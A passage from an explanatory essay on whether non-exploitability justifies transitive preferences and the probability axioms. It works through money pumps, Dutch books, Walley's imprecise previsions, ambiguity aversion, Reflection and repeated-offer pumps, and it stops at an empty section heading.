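# Non-exploitability as the basis for transitive preferences and coherent probabilities

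## What does it mean for beliefs or preferences to be exploitable?

Decision theory studies how people should choose, given what they want and believe. Its standard version lets them want and believe nearly anything, as long as their preferences are transitive and their degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. One argument for these rules, now about a century old, is that people who break them are exploitable. This means that a trader who knows no more than they do can offer them a series of trades or bets in which they find every step acceptable, but which leaves them worse off than refusing every step. A series that exploits someone's preferences is called a money pump, and one that exploits their beliefs is called a Dutch book.

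### Preferences and the money pump

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, taking into account everything one cares about. Strict preference and indifference can both be defined in terms of "at least as good as". Someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, but not coffee at least as good as tea, strictly prefers tea. Someone who finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent. A person can have a preference between two options without having thought about them beforehand. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them.

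Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange violates completeness, because they neither prefer one nor are indifferent, which is called a preferential gap. A gap looks much like indifference from the outside, but a small bonus can distinguish them. If a penny is added to the apple, someone who was indifferent will now take the apple, while someone with a gap may still be unable to compare the two.

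Transitivity requires that anyone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not a difference of one. If only taste counts, the drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, which already violates transitivity. If the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and so chooses the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same, the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this are called cyclic.

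Cyclic preferences can arise from fairly sensible ways of comparing options. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives several examples, including a lawn that people can cross to save time. Each crossing does damage too slight to see, so the walker always prefers to make one more. But enough crossings spoil the lawn, and the walker would rather have it untouched than have all the minutes saved, which completes the cycle.

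A story about an academic job shows what someone with cyclic preferences can lose. In Gustafsson's telling, set in 1955, a newly appointed academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs the extra $500, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the $1,000 difference in pay between A and C outweighs rank, so the academic prefers C to A. The dean, who knows these preferences, secretly charges the academic $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer C again.

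Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers C to A would still prefer C after giving up some sum, perhaps a very small one. If the bribe is small enough, then, the academic would rather pay it and get C than keep A. The academic could avoid the loss by foreseeing the third trade and turning down the second. That stops this particular pump, but philosophers have since designed others that exploit people with foresight.

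### Credences and the Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The usual way to connect credences with money is a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the customary assumption that someone with credence 0.7 in a claim will buy this bet for $0.70 or less and sell it for $0.70 or more. Their betting price is the price at which they would either buy or sell, here $0.70.

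Credences are coherent if they obey the three basic probability axioms. First, no credence is below 0 or above 1. Second, a claim that is true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1. Third, if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. For example, if someone has credence 0.2 that horse A will win a race and 0.3 that horse B will, their credence that A or B will win must be 0.5.

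Suppose Ann has credence 0.51 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.51 that it will not. The third axiom requires her credence in "it will rain or it won't" to be 1.02, but the second requires it to be 1, so her credences are incoherent. A bookmaker who knows her betting prices sells her a $1 bet on each claim.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for $0.51 | +$0.49 | −$0.51 |
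| Bet on no rain, bought for $0.51 | −$0.51 | +$0.49 |
| Both bets together | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

Ann has paid $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1, so she loses $0.02 whatever the weather. Each bet looks fair to her on its own. By her own credence, the bet on rain has a 0.51 chance of gaining $0.49 and a 0.49 chance of losing $0.51, which averages out at zero, and the same goes for the other bet. With stakes of $1,000, she would lose $20. If her credences had both been 0.49, she would also lose $0.02, because she would have sold the two bets for $0.98 and owed $1 whatever the weather.

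A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's betting prices but together certain to lose the agent money. The Dutch book theorem shows that every violation of the axioms, not just Ann's, exposes the agent to a Dutch book.

### What counts as exploitation

An agent is exploitable if someone who knows no more than the agent can offer a series of trades or bets that leaves the agent worse off than refusing them all, even though each one is acceptable given the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The definition needs these conditions because many ways of losing money have nothing to do with exploitation.

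Bad luck is the most common of them. Suppose someone pays $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they have lost $0.50, but they were equally likely to gain $0.50. Ann, by contrast, loses two cents in both columns of the table, and she could have worked that out before placing either bet.

A certain loss is also not enough if the other side knows more. A bookmaker who has already seen the result of a race can take money from even the most reasonable bettor. Gustafsson therefore counts a money pump against someone's preferences only if they know in advance the whole series of offers they face. The dean in the story could pass this test by explaining his plan at the start. He needs to know the academic's preferences, but the academic knows them too.

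The phrase "by one's own attitudes" also matters, because a loss counts against an agent's attitudes only if those attitudes made each step acceptable. A mugging or a slip of the pen in a contract also leaves the victim poorer, but neither is evidence of anything wrong with the victim's preferences. The agent's attitudes also determine whether the result is a loss at all. Gustafsson calls the final holding a "souring" of the original one, meaning that it is the same except for being certainly inferior in some respect the agent cares about. Money is just a convenient example. An academic with no interest in money would lose nothing that mattered to them by paying the dean, so an exploiter would have to ask for something else.

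The condition "could have been kept for free" matters because paying for things is normal. If the academic had given the dean $20 for contract C and left the room, they would have held something they preferred to A even after the payment. The trouble comes only when the money buys back what they had at the start. One might want a broader test, which counts it as a bad sign to pay for anything that another sequence of choices would have provided for free. Gustafsson considers such a case, the Three-Way Money Pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences picks one of three branches and, whichever they pick, goes on to pay for an option that another branch offered for free. But a person who starts with A may end up with C minus a small fee, which they may well prefer to A, and the trader has had to give up C.

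The broader test would also count people as exploitable when nothing is wrong with their preferences. Imagine an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the money a person has received so far, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Someone who simply prefers more money to less has to stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, accepting one more offer would have earned them more, so they cannot avoid forgoing a sure gain. This is why the definition compares a person's choices with refusing all the offers, rather than with the best choices they could have made.

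Beliefs or preferences can be exploitable without ever being exploited, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the "sure loss" in a Dutch book is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets. Ann's credences are exploitable even if she never meets a clever bookmaker, or meets one and declines to bet.

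### Origins of the argument

The argument about beliefs goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone who violates the probability axioms could have a book made against them, and scholars have argued ever since over what he meant to show by it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and gave it a much larger role. In *La prévision* (1937), he equated a degree of belief with a betting price per unit of stake, and called degrees of belief coherent when no set of bets at those prices guaranteed a loss. Many writers now use "coherent" to mean obeying the probability axioms. Given the Dutch book theorem and its converse, both definitions pick out the same degrees of belief, at least with suitable restrictions on which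 bets to allow.

The dean first appeared as "a cynical department head" in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, where Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) credited the inspiration for the pump to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their academic, Mr. S., pays $25 for each trade, and the story ends as the department head proposes the third. Before introducing the pump, they gave another argument against cyclic preferences. A rational choice, they wrote, is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and Mr. S. cannot make such a choice because whichever job he takes, there is another he prefers. They also noted that if Mr. S. had changed his mind about the jobs between choices, his choices would not show that his preferences were cyclic.

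The same paper describes something like a money pump for people whose preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, such as a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. This person will make an even swap of a cup with three lumps of sugar for a cup with two, then another even swap for a cup with one, and end up with a cup they like less than the first. Davidson and colleagues took this to be inconsistent with the belief that the first cup was better.

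### The dispute

Rabinowicz splits what he calls the orthodox view of cyclic preferences into the claim that a trader can pump money out of people who have them and the claim that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. He accepts the first claim and doubts the second. The same division applies to credences, so people who agree about which attitudes are exploitable may still disagree about what is wrong with them. On the exploitability view, intransitive preferences and incoherent credences are irrational because they make their holder exploitable, while on the inconsistency view they are irrational because they conflict with one another, and the lost money only reveals the conflict. On the inconsistency view, Ann's mistake is to put a total price of $1.02 on what amounts to a certain dollar, which would be just as much a mistake if there were no bookmakers. Ramsey and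 de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, although textbooks and papers often present the argument they started as a warning about losses.

It is also unclear how literally to take the axioms. Credences of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation violate them, and so do credences of 0.9 in both, but the first pair allows a sure loss of two cents on a one-dollar stake and the second allows a sure loss of eighty cents. It may be impossible to satisfy the axioms perfectly, because on one common reading the second axiom requires full credence in every logical truth, and no general procedure can determine whether a given sentence is a logical truth. Perhaps the axioms are exact requirements that everyone fails to some extent, or perhaps they approximate the more attainable standard of resisting the exploiters one could actually meet.

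## Does avoiding sure loss require the probability axioms?

For each way of violating a probability axiom, the proof of the Dutch book theorem constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The constructions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and use $1 bets.

### A book for each axiom

The first axiom keeps prices between $0 and $1. Someone with a price of $1.10 will buy the bet for $1.10, and since it never pays more than $1, they lose at least ten cents. Someone with a price of minus $0.10 will pay a bookmaker ten cents to take the bet, and will also owe the bookmaker $1 if the claim is true.

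The second axiom requires a price of $1 for any claim that is true by logic alone. If someone's price for "it will rain or it won't" is $0.90, the bookmaker buys the bet from them for $0.90 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

The third axiom requires prices to add up when two claims cannot both be true. Suppose a bettor's price is $0.30 for horse A to win, $0.40 for horse B, and $0.60 for "A or B". The last price should be $0.70. The bookmaker sells the bettor the bets on A and B and buys the bet on "A or B".

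| | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A, bought for $0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Bet on B, bought for $0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Bet on "A or B", sold for $0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| All three together | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The bettor pays out $0.70 and takes in $0.60. The payoffs then cancel, because if either horse wins, the bettor collects $1 on that horse and owes $1 on "A or B", and if neither wins, nobody owes anything. So the bettor always loses ten cents, the difference between the price of "A or B" and the sum of the prices of A and B. If the bettor had priced "A or B" at $0.80 instead, the bookmaker would have reversed all three bets and gained the same ten cents.

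### Are coherent people safe?

As the philosopher Alan Hájek has stressed, this is a reason to obey the axioms only if people who obey them are better protected against sure loss. The argument therefore also needs the converse of the first theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this converse in 1955, showing that if someone's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices is certain to lose them money.

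The proof, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out, only requires thinking about expected values. Suppose the bettor corrects the price of "A or B" to $0.70. A bookmaker may now choose any stakes: *a* dollars on A, *b* on B and *c* on "A or B", with a negative number meaning that the bettor sells the bet. The bettor's gains are then:

- 0.7*a* − 0.4*b* + 0.3*c* if A wins
- −0.3*a* + 0.6*b* + 0.3*c* if B wins
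- −0.3*a* − 0.4*b* − 0.7*c* if neither wins

If we average these gains, weighted by the bettor's credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the terms cancel and the average is zero. Three losses cannot average to zero, so the bettor does not lose in every case, whatever stakes the bookmaker picks.

People who are safe from Dutch books may still have terrible credences. Someone who knows that a coin is fair but has credence 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails violates the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. But their credences obey all three axioms, and as *An almost-Dutch Book argument for the Principal Principle* (2018) explains, the converse theorem means that nobody can make a Dutch book against them. They will still probably lose money if they bet often.

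### Bets taken singly and bets taken together

The Dutch book for the third axiom combines three bets, so it works only if someone who finds each bet acceptable also finds the set acceptable. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to this assumption in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple counterexample. A traveller has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They would happily spend $2 on either of two bets for a chance to win the price of a magazine, but they wouldn't place both, because then they might have to walk home.

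One reply is to keep the stakes small. If each bet costs two cents, the traveller can lose both and still catch the bus. De Finetti limited the stakes for this kind of reason, although Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Another reply is to measure the bets in utility, meaning how much the bettor values each result, instead of in dollars. But this still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values.

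The third axiom says that credences add up in a certain way, and the argument for it assumes that the values of bets add up, which is uncomfortably close to the conclusion. In the theory of desirable gambles, a modern descendant of de Finetti's approach, this assumption is an axiom. *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) lists it separately from the rule against accepting a sure loss. In the paper's example, Alice accepts a gamble on a fair coin that wins 1.5 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails. If she also accepted a gamble that loses 2 on heads and wins 0.5 on tails, the additivity axiom would commit her to the pair, which loses 0.5 either way. Without that axiom, she would not break the rule against sure losses, because neither gamble is a sure loss by itself.

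I don't think this defeats the argument when the bets are small and the people making them care about money in the ordinary way. But the argument for the third axiom does depend on a premise about how people value things. The Dutch books for the first two axioms avoid this problem because each needs only a single bet.

### Sure gains

Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. If the bookmaker had bought the bets on A and B and sold the bet on "A or B", the bettor would have made ten cents in every case. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". Coherent people cannot make a sure gain at their own betting prices, for the same reason that they cannot make a sure loss. So if the possibility of sure losses is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of sure gains looks like an equally good reason to break them.

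Hájek's repair includes bets at better prices than a person's own, since people accept those too. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will buy a bet that pays $1 on each for $0.40, which gets them a certain dollar for $0.80. Coherent people can therefore make sure gains too. But sure losses are possible only for people who break the axioms, because the bets a coherent person accepts each have an expected value of zero or more, and such bets cannot add up to a certain loss.

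Who picks the direction of the bets also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bookmaker in a competitive market is trying to win, so an incoherent bettor would make a sure gain only if the bookmaker made a mistake. Someone who dealt only with generous bookmakers, who always picked the direction that guaranteed the bettor a gain, might still benefit from being incoherent.

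### Separate prices for buying and selling

All these books assume that people have a single betting price for each bet. De Finetti required this, so anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price had to be happy to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned the requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley built a large theory without it in 1991. In Walley's theory, a person has a highest buying price for each bet, called its lower prevision, and a lowest selling price, called its upper prevision. At prices between the two, the person may decline both to buy and to sell.

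Suppose a bettor will buy a bet on some claim A, or a bet on not-A, for $0.40 and will sell either for $0.60. Many people would bet this way on something they know little about. A bookmaker who sells them both bets receives $0.80 and owes $1. A bookmaker who buys both pays $1.20 and collects $1. Buying a bet from them and selling it back also loses the bookmaker $0.20. No combination of these deals guarantees the bookmaker a profit, because each deal would look favourable to someone with credence 0.5 in A, and favourable deals cannot add up to a sure loss. But the bettor need not have credence 0.5, or any other single credence, since any number from 0.4 to 0.6 fits the prices equally well.

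If the bettor's buying and selling prices were the same, the usual axioms would hold again. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) cites a theorem of Walley's that, for such prices, avoiding sure loss is enough for full coherence. The Dutch book argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption of a single price.

Someone with separate buying and selling prices can avoid sure loss even if their prices are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a bettor will pay at most $0.20 for a bet that pays $1 if horse A wins, at most $0.20 for the same bet on horse B, and at most $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if either horse wins. Nobody can use these prices to sell the bettor a certain loss, because if each horse had a 0.25 chance of winning, every bet would be worth more than the bettor pays for it. But the bets on A and B together pay exactly what the bet on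 "A or B" pays, so the bettor will pay $0.40 for the two separate bets but won't pay $0.35 for a single bet with the same payoff.

Walley's stronger condition, which he calls coherence, rules this out. It requires that no combination of the deals someone already accepts should amount to paying more for a bet than their stated highest price. The formal version compares two sums. Let P(A) be the highest buying price for a bet on A, and let 1<sub>A</sub> be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Buying the bet at a stake of *s* then gains *s*(1<sub>A</sub> − P(A)). The prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of claims and every choice of non-negative stakes, the total

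*s*₁(1<sub>A₁</sub> − P(A₁)) + … + *s*ₙ(1<sub>Aₙ</sub> − P(Aₙ))

is zero or more in at least one outcome. They are coherent in Walley's sense if the same holds after subtracting one more term, *s*₀(1<sub>A₀</sub> − P(A₀)), for any claim A₀. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes the difference in terms of bets: the weaker condition considers only bets in favour of the claims, and the stronger one also allows at most one bet against.

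For the two horses, a $1 bet on each minus a $1 bet on "A or B" loses ten cents in every outcome, because the payoffs cancel and the prices leave −0.20 − 0.20 + 0.30. The prices therefore fail Walley's condition. The arithmetic is the same as in the Dutch book against the bettor with a single set of prices, but this bettor never agreed to sell "A or B" for $0.30, so no bookmaker can collect the ten cents. The prices conflict with one another, as irrational attitudes do on the inconsistency view, but they don't make the bettor exploitable.

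The bettor could remove the conflict by raising the third price to $0.40. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) includes the general result that if someone's buying prices avoid sure loss, there is a lowest set of coherent prices that is at least as high as the original prices on every bet.

Someone can also avoid sure loss while offering only $0.50 for a bet that is certain to pay $1, or while offering more for a bet on A than for a bet on "A or B". *Convex Imprecise Previsions* calls the condition "too weak" for such reasons. Even Walley's coherence permits a person to have no opinions. If Alice knows nothing about a coin, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, she may accept only gambles that cannot lose, so she will pay nothing for a bet on heads and won't sell one for less than $1. Walley's condition guarantees that there is a set of probability functions such that each buying price is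 the lowest expected value that any of them gives the bet. Alice's set contains every probability function.

Non-exploitability alone is weaker than the probability axioms, at least when people place all their bets at once. Avoiding sure loss gives someone a reason to adopt a single probability function only if something else requires them to have a single price for each bet.

### Ambiguity and a sequence of choices

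The bettor who buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.60 may still be exploitable through a series of choices, with new information arriving between them. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, the philosophers Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct such a series for anyone who cares whether the evidence about a claim is ambiguous. Many people do care in a case that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains red and black balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Someone who is ambiguity-averse would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if a ball of a given colour is drawn from the first urn than the same ticket for the second urn, whichever colour it is.

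Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will announce only whether the two colours match. If they match, a red ticket on the familiar urn and a red ticket on the mystery urn win or lose together, so neither is better, and the same is true of the black tickets. If the colours differ, a red ticket on the mystery urn wins exactly when a black ticket on the familiar urn does. A person who hears this must now either prefer one colour on the familiar urn or be indifferent between the two.

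If they find black on the familiar urn at least as good as red, then red on the mystery urn must also be at least as good as red on the familiar urn, since it now wins in the same cases as black on the familiar urn. So their original preference for the familiar red ticket will disappear whichever announcement they hear. If they instead prefer red on the familiar urn, the same reasoning shows that their original preference for the familiar black ticket will disappear. Either way, they can predict that they will lose one of their present preferences, whatever the announcement is.

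A trader can profit in the case where the red preference vanishes. Suppose the person holds a red ticket on the familiar urn with a one-cent fee attached. The trader offers to end the matter now, with no announcement and no further offers, if the person accepts a two-cent fee instead. If the person refuses, they will hear the announcement and can then swap their ticket for a red ticket on the mystery urn with no fee. They know they would make that swap, because by then the mystery ticket will seem at least as good as the familiar one, and it has no fee. But they now prefer the familiar ticket, even with a two-cent fee, to the mystery ticket. So they pay the extra cent to prevent themselves from swapping, although they could have kept the ticket with the one-cent fee by refusing every offer.

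Ellsberg had denied that people with these preferences throw away anything they value. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein described an ambiguity-averse person without foresight who chose a plan that was certain to do worse than another. They thought that foresight would avoid the problem. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* also claims that nobody can pump money out of ambiguity-averse people. But in Elga and Gustafsson's example, the person pays because they have foresight. Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for people without foresight, who trade a slightly better mystery ticket for a familiar one and then, after the announcement, trade that for an ordinary mystery ticket.

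The argument relies on fairly modest assumptions about how news affects preferences. The main one, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, is that once someone has ruled out an outcome, what a ticket would have paid in that outcome no longer affects their choices. This seems hard to deny. Like the dean's scheme, the argument also relies on a fee too small to change the person's mind, and it assumes that the person does not follow a plan to refuse every offer.

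More importantly, this pump applies only to people with complete preferences. Some ambiguity-averse people have them, such as those who value every bet at its lowest expected value across a set of probability functions. But the bettor with prices of $0.40 and $0.60 may have a preferential gap between those prices, and then the pump does not apply. For such people, Elga and Gustafsson defer to Gustafsson's separate argument that gaps are themselves exploitable. Whether non-exploitability requires a single probability function therefore depends on whether it requires complete preferences.

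Elga and Gustafsson also grant that their argument needs a counterpart to the converse theorem, showing that suitable people without ambiguity aversion are safe from exploitation. Gustafsson makes a similar claim in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that people who maximise expected utility and use foresight avoid exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite.

### Which sure losses count?

In the cases so far, people avoid exploitation without obeying the axioms. People who seem reasonable can also face sure losses.

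Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might have credence 0.5 in it. If they sell a bet for $0.50 that pays $1 if the theorem is true, they are certain to lose fifty cents, because mathematical truths are necessary. Whether they violate the axioms depends on how the second axiom is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes versions that require full credence in the truths of propositional logic, in all logical truths, or in all necessary truths, including the truth that nothing is both red and green all over. On the narrower versions, a person can obey every axiom and still face a sure loss, so the converse theorem holds only with a suitable reading of "sure".

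The wider versions have an odd consequence. Suppose someone must price a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true, and they know the claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but not which. Any price between $0 and $1 exposes them to a sure loss, whereas a guess of $0 or $1 might be exactly right. Avoiding sure loss therefore favours the guess, even if their evidence supports a credence of 0.5.

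If this is not exploitation because a bookmaker who knows the answer knows more than the bettor, then someone who doubts that it will either rain or not rain has the same excuse. To keep the second axiom, we have to distinguish what bettors could be expected to work out from what they couldn't, as theories of bettors with limited computing power try to do.

Someone whose credences obey the three axioms can still face a sure loss if infinitely many bets are allowed. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every whole number, and a bettor has no reason to favour any of them. If the bettor gave every ticket the same positive credence, the credences for enough tickets would add up to more than 1. So a bettor who treats the tickets equally must have credence 0 in each, while being certain that some ticket will win. These credences obey the three axioms but violate countable additivity, which extends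 the third axiom to infinite lists of claims. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on every ticket for nothing, and the bettor will owe $1 when one of them wins. With any finite number of bets, the winning ticket might be one that the bookmaker missed, so the loss isn't certain and Kemeny and Lehman's theorem still holds.

Nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets, so this book poses no practical danger. It can support countable additivity only by revealing an inconsistency. But treating all the tickets equally does not look inconsistent, and both de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage denied that rationality requires countable additivity.

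Reflection requires people to trust their future credences. Someone's current credence in a claim, on the supposition that they will later have credence 0.9 in it, should be 0.9, and similarly for other numbers. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* gives the example of Delia, who has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and irrationally have credence 0.9 that they are healthy. Since being drunk is no evidence about kebabs, her current credence on the supposition that this will happen is still 0.7.

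A bookmaker offers Delia three bets. The first costs £0.04 and pays £0.20 if her credence at 10pm is 0.9. In the second, she sells a bet that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy. She sells it for £0.70, and it is cancelled if her 10pm credence is not 0.9. In the third, if her credence at 10pm is 0.9, the bookmaker offers to sell her the same £1 bet for £0.90.

| | Credence at 10pm is 0.9 | Credence at 10pm is not 0.9 |
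|---|---|---|
| Bet on her later credence | +£0.16 | −£0.04 |
| Selling and buying the kebab bet | −£0.20 | £0.00 |
| Total | −£0.04 | −£0.04 |

Delia finds each bet fair when she is offered it, but together they cost her four pence whatever happens. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) prove more generally that, in a finite setting, someone's earlier credences are safe from a money pump across time exactly when they are a weighted average of the credences that person might have later. They take exploitability to show irrationality, so they conclude that only such averages should count as prior credences.

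Delia's case, by contrast, suggests that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. The bookmaker needs to know only her credences at the time of each offer, and she would have done better to refuse all three bets, so she meets every condition for being exploitable. Yet it isn't irrational to suspect that one will get drunk and believe something silly. One could reply that the book does reveal an irrational credence, the one she has at 10pm. But Reflection implies that Delia is irrational while she is still sober, because she doesn't defer to her future drunk self.

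Mahtani proposes a test that separates Delia from people who break the probability axioms. It uses a standard definition of logical consistency: a set of sentences is consistent if its non-logical words can be reinterpreted so that every sentence is true. "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because it could be true if its words had different meanings. Adding "there is a pencil that is not a fish" makes the set inconsistent, because no meanings of "pencil" and "fish" make both sentences true. On Mahtani's test, a set of bets shows someone to be incoherent only if it would lose them money under every such reinterpretation.

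Mahtani's character Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He pays £1.10 for two bets that together return £1. He would still lose ten pence if "whales" meant fish and "mammals" meant pencils, so he fails the test. She says everyone who violates the probability axioms fails it.

Delia passes, because her sure loss depended on what "credence" means, whereas Alan's depended only on the meanings of "all" and "not". Her kebab bet with the lapsing condition depends on whether the sentence "Delia's credence at 10pm is 0.9" is true, while the bookmaker's last offer depends on what her credence really is. If "credence" meant something else, that sentence could be false even though her credence had risen to 0.9. If "kebabs are healthy" were also true, she would lose four pence on the first bet, the second would lapse, and she would make ten pence on the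 third, for a net gain of six pence.

People who are unsure of their own credences also pass the test. Suppose Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence in that claim is 0.75. A bookmaker who can see her credences could pay her £0.80 for a bet that returns £1 if her credence is 0.75, and be certain to gain £0.20. That seems a harsh penalty for imperfect self-knowledge. Charlotte passes the test because she might have kept the £0.80 if "credence" had meant something else.

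By the same reasoning, the lottery bettor would seem to pass. We could reinterpret "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on so that they are all false and some unnumbered ticket wins, and the bettor would then owe nothing. Reinterpretation doesn't help people who are unsure of a logical truth, since logical truths are true on every interpretation. Even people who doubt that there are at least two things fail the test, although that claim, which contains only logical words, is hardly a truth of logic. To deal with this, Mahtani suggests that the bookmaker should have no knowledge of the world that would rule out a logical possibility.

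Her test uses a narrower criterion than exploitability. Delia's loss of four pence is just as certain as Alan's loss of ten, and Delia could just as easily have avoided it by refusing to bet. If only Alan is irrational, the reason must be the logical relation between his credences, and that explanation is much closer to the inconsistency view.

Mahtani leaves one important case open. Under Conditionalization, people who learn some evidence should adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition of that evidence. A science student, Fred, has credence 0.7 in his pet hypothesis on the supposition that an experiment goes well, but he will get overexcited and jump to 0.9 if it does. A bookmaker can use the same three bets as before, with the result of the experiment in place of Delia's credence. These bets lose Fred money under every interpretation if the bookmaker knows beforehand how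 he would react, but it isn't clear that a bookmaker should have this knowledge. Someone who was certain a year ago that they were eating meatballs for dinner, and has since forgotten, also seems to be at fault under Conditionalization.

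## Does avoiding exploitation require transitive preferences?

The academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A pays the dean for three trades that lead back to A. For simplicity, suppose the dean makes the first two trades for free and charges $1 for the last. The academic prefers A minus $1 to B, and prefers C to both A and A minus $1.

### Seeing the offers coming

Suppose the dean explains the whole scheme at the start and adds that any refusal will end it. An academic who uses backward induction first predicts what they would do at the last offer, then uses that prediction to judge the offer before it.

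| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap B for A and pay $1 | A minus $1 | B | Accept |
| Second: swap C for B | A minus $1 | C | Refuse |
| First: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

So the academic swaps A for C, turns down B, and ends up with a contract they prefer to the original without paying anything. In Rabinowicz's version, every trade carries a small fee, so the academic pays once, but still gets a contract they prefer to the original.

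People who correctly predict their later choices avoid every money pump of this form, however many options and rounds it has. As Rabinowicz argues, they know what they will end up with if they make the first trade. Refusing it would leave them with what they already have, so they make it only if they prefer the result.

Planning helps less than predicting one's later choices. Someone might choose the best available result and aim for it without asking whether they will stick to the plan. With cyclic preferences, every result is worse than some other, so they need a different rule for choosing. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a rule that rejects an option only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. The rule rejects A minus $1, because A meets both conditions, but it allows the academic to aim for B. Once they hold B, A is no longer available for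 free, and the same rule allows them to pay the dollar for it.

### Offers that come back

Rabinowicz accepted in 1995 that foresight stops the money pump. Two years later he found a pump that foresight doesn't stop, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses.

Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers. Each time, the dean offers to exchange the academic's current contract for another: A for C, C for B, or B plus $1 for A. The result depends only on how many offers the academic accepts. Accepting none leaves them with A, one with C, two with B, and all three with A minus $1.

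In the last round, the academic will accept whatever the dean offers, because it is always something they prefer to their current contract. If they have already made one trade by the second round, accepting will lead to A minus $1 and refusing will lead to B. They prefer A minus $1, so they accept. If they refused the first offer, accepting the second will lead to B and refusing it will lead to C. They prefer B, so again they accept. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A minus $1 and refusing it leads to B, so they accept all three offers and pay $1 for the contract they started with. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never outweigh the preference for the next option.

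This reasoning requires the academic to expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Suppose they instead expect that, if they accept the first trade, they will stubbornly hold on to C until the end. Accepting then leads to C and refusing leads to B, so they should refuse. This makes accepting a mistake, so the stubbornness they predict would only follow a mistake. They might well predict it and still choose rationally at the start, in which case they end up with B and the dean gets nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* concludes that the argument from repeated offers relies on too strong an assumption, since people who have already chosen irrationally need not keep trusting their own rationality.

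In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty accuses Rabinowicz of an error. Rabinowicz had written that only the last step of the short pump comes after an irrational choice, and that what is rational at that step doesn't depend on any further predictions. In context, the remark is about the standard pump, and it is correct there. But Dougherty is right that it would be false of the repeated offers, because refusing the first offer is already a mistake and two more rounds follow. Rabinowicz also replies that in a short series, someone confident in their own rationality could attribute a mistake to chance. Dougherty answers that not everyone is so confident, and that two mistakes in a row would look more like a habit than chance.

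### Paying up front

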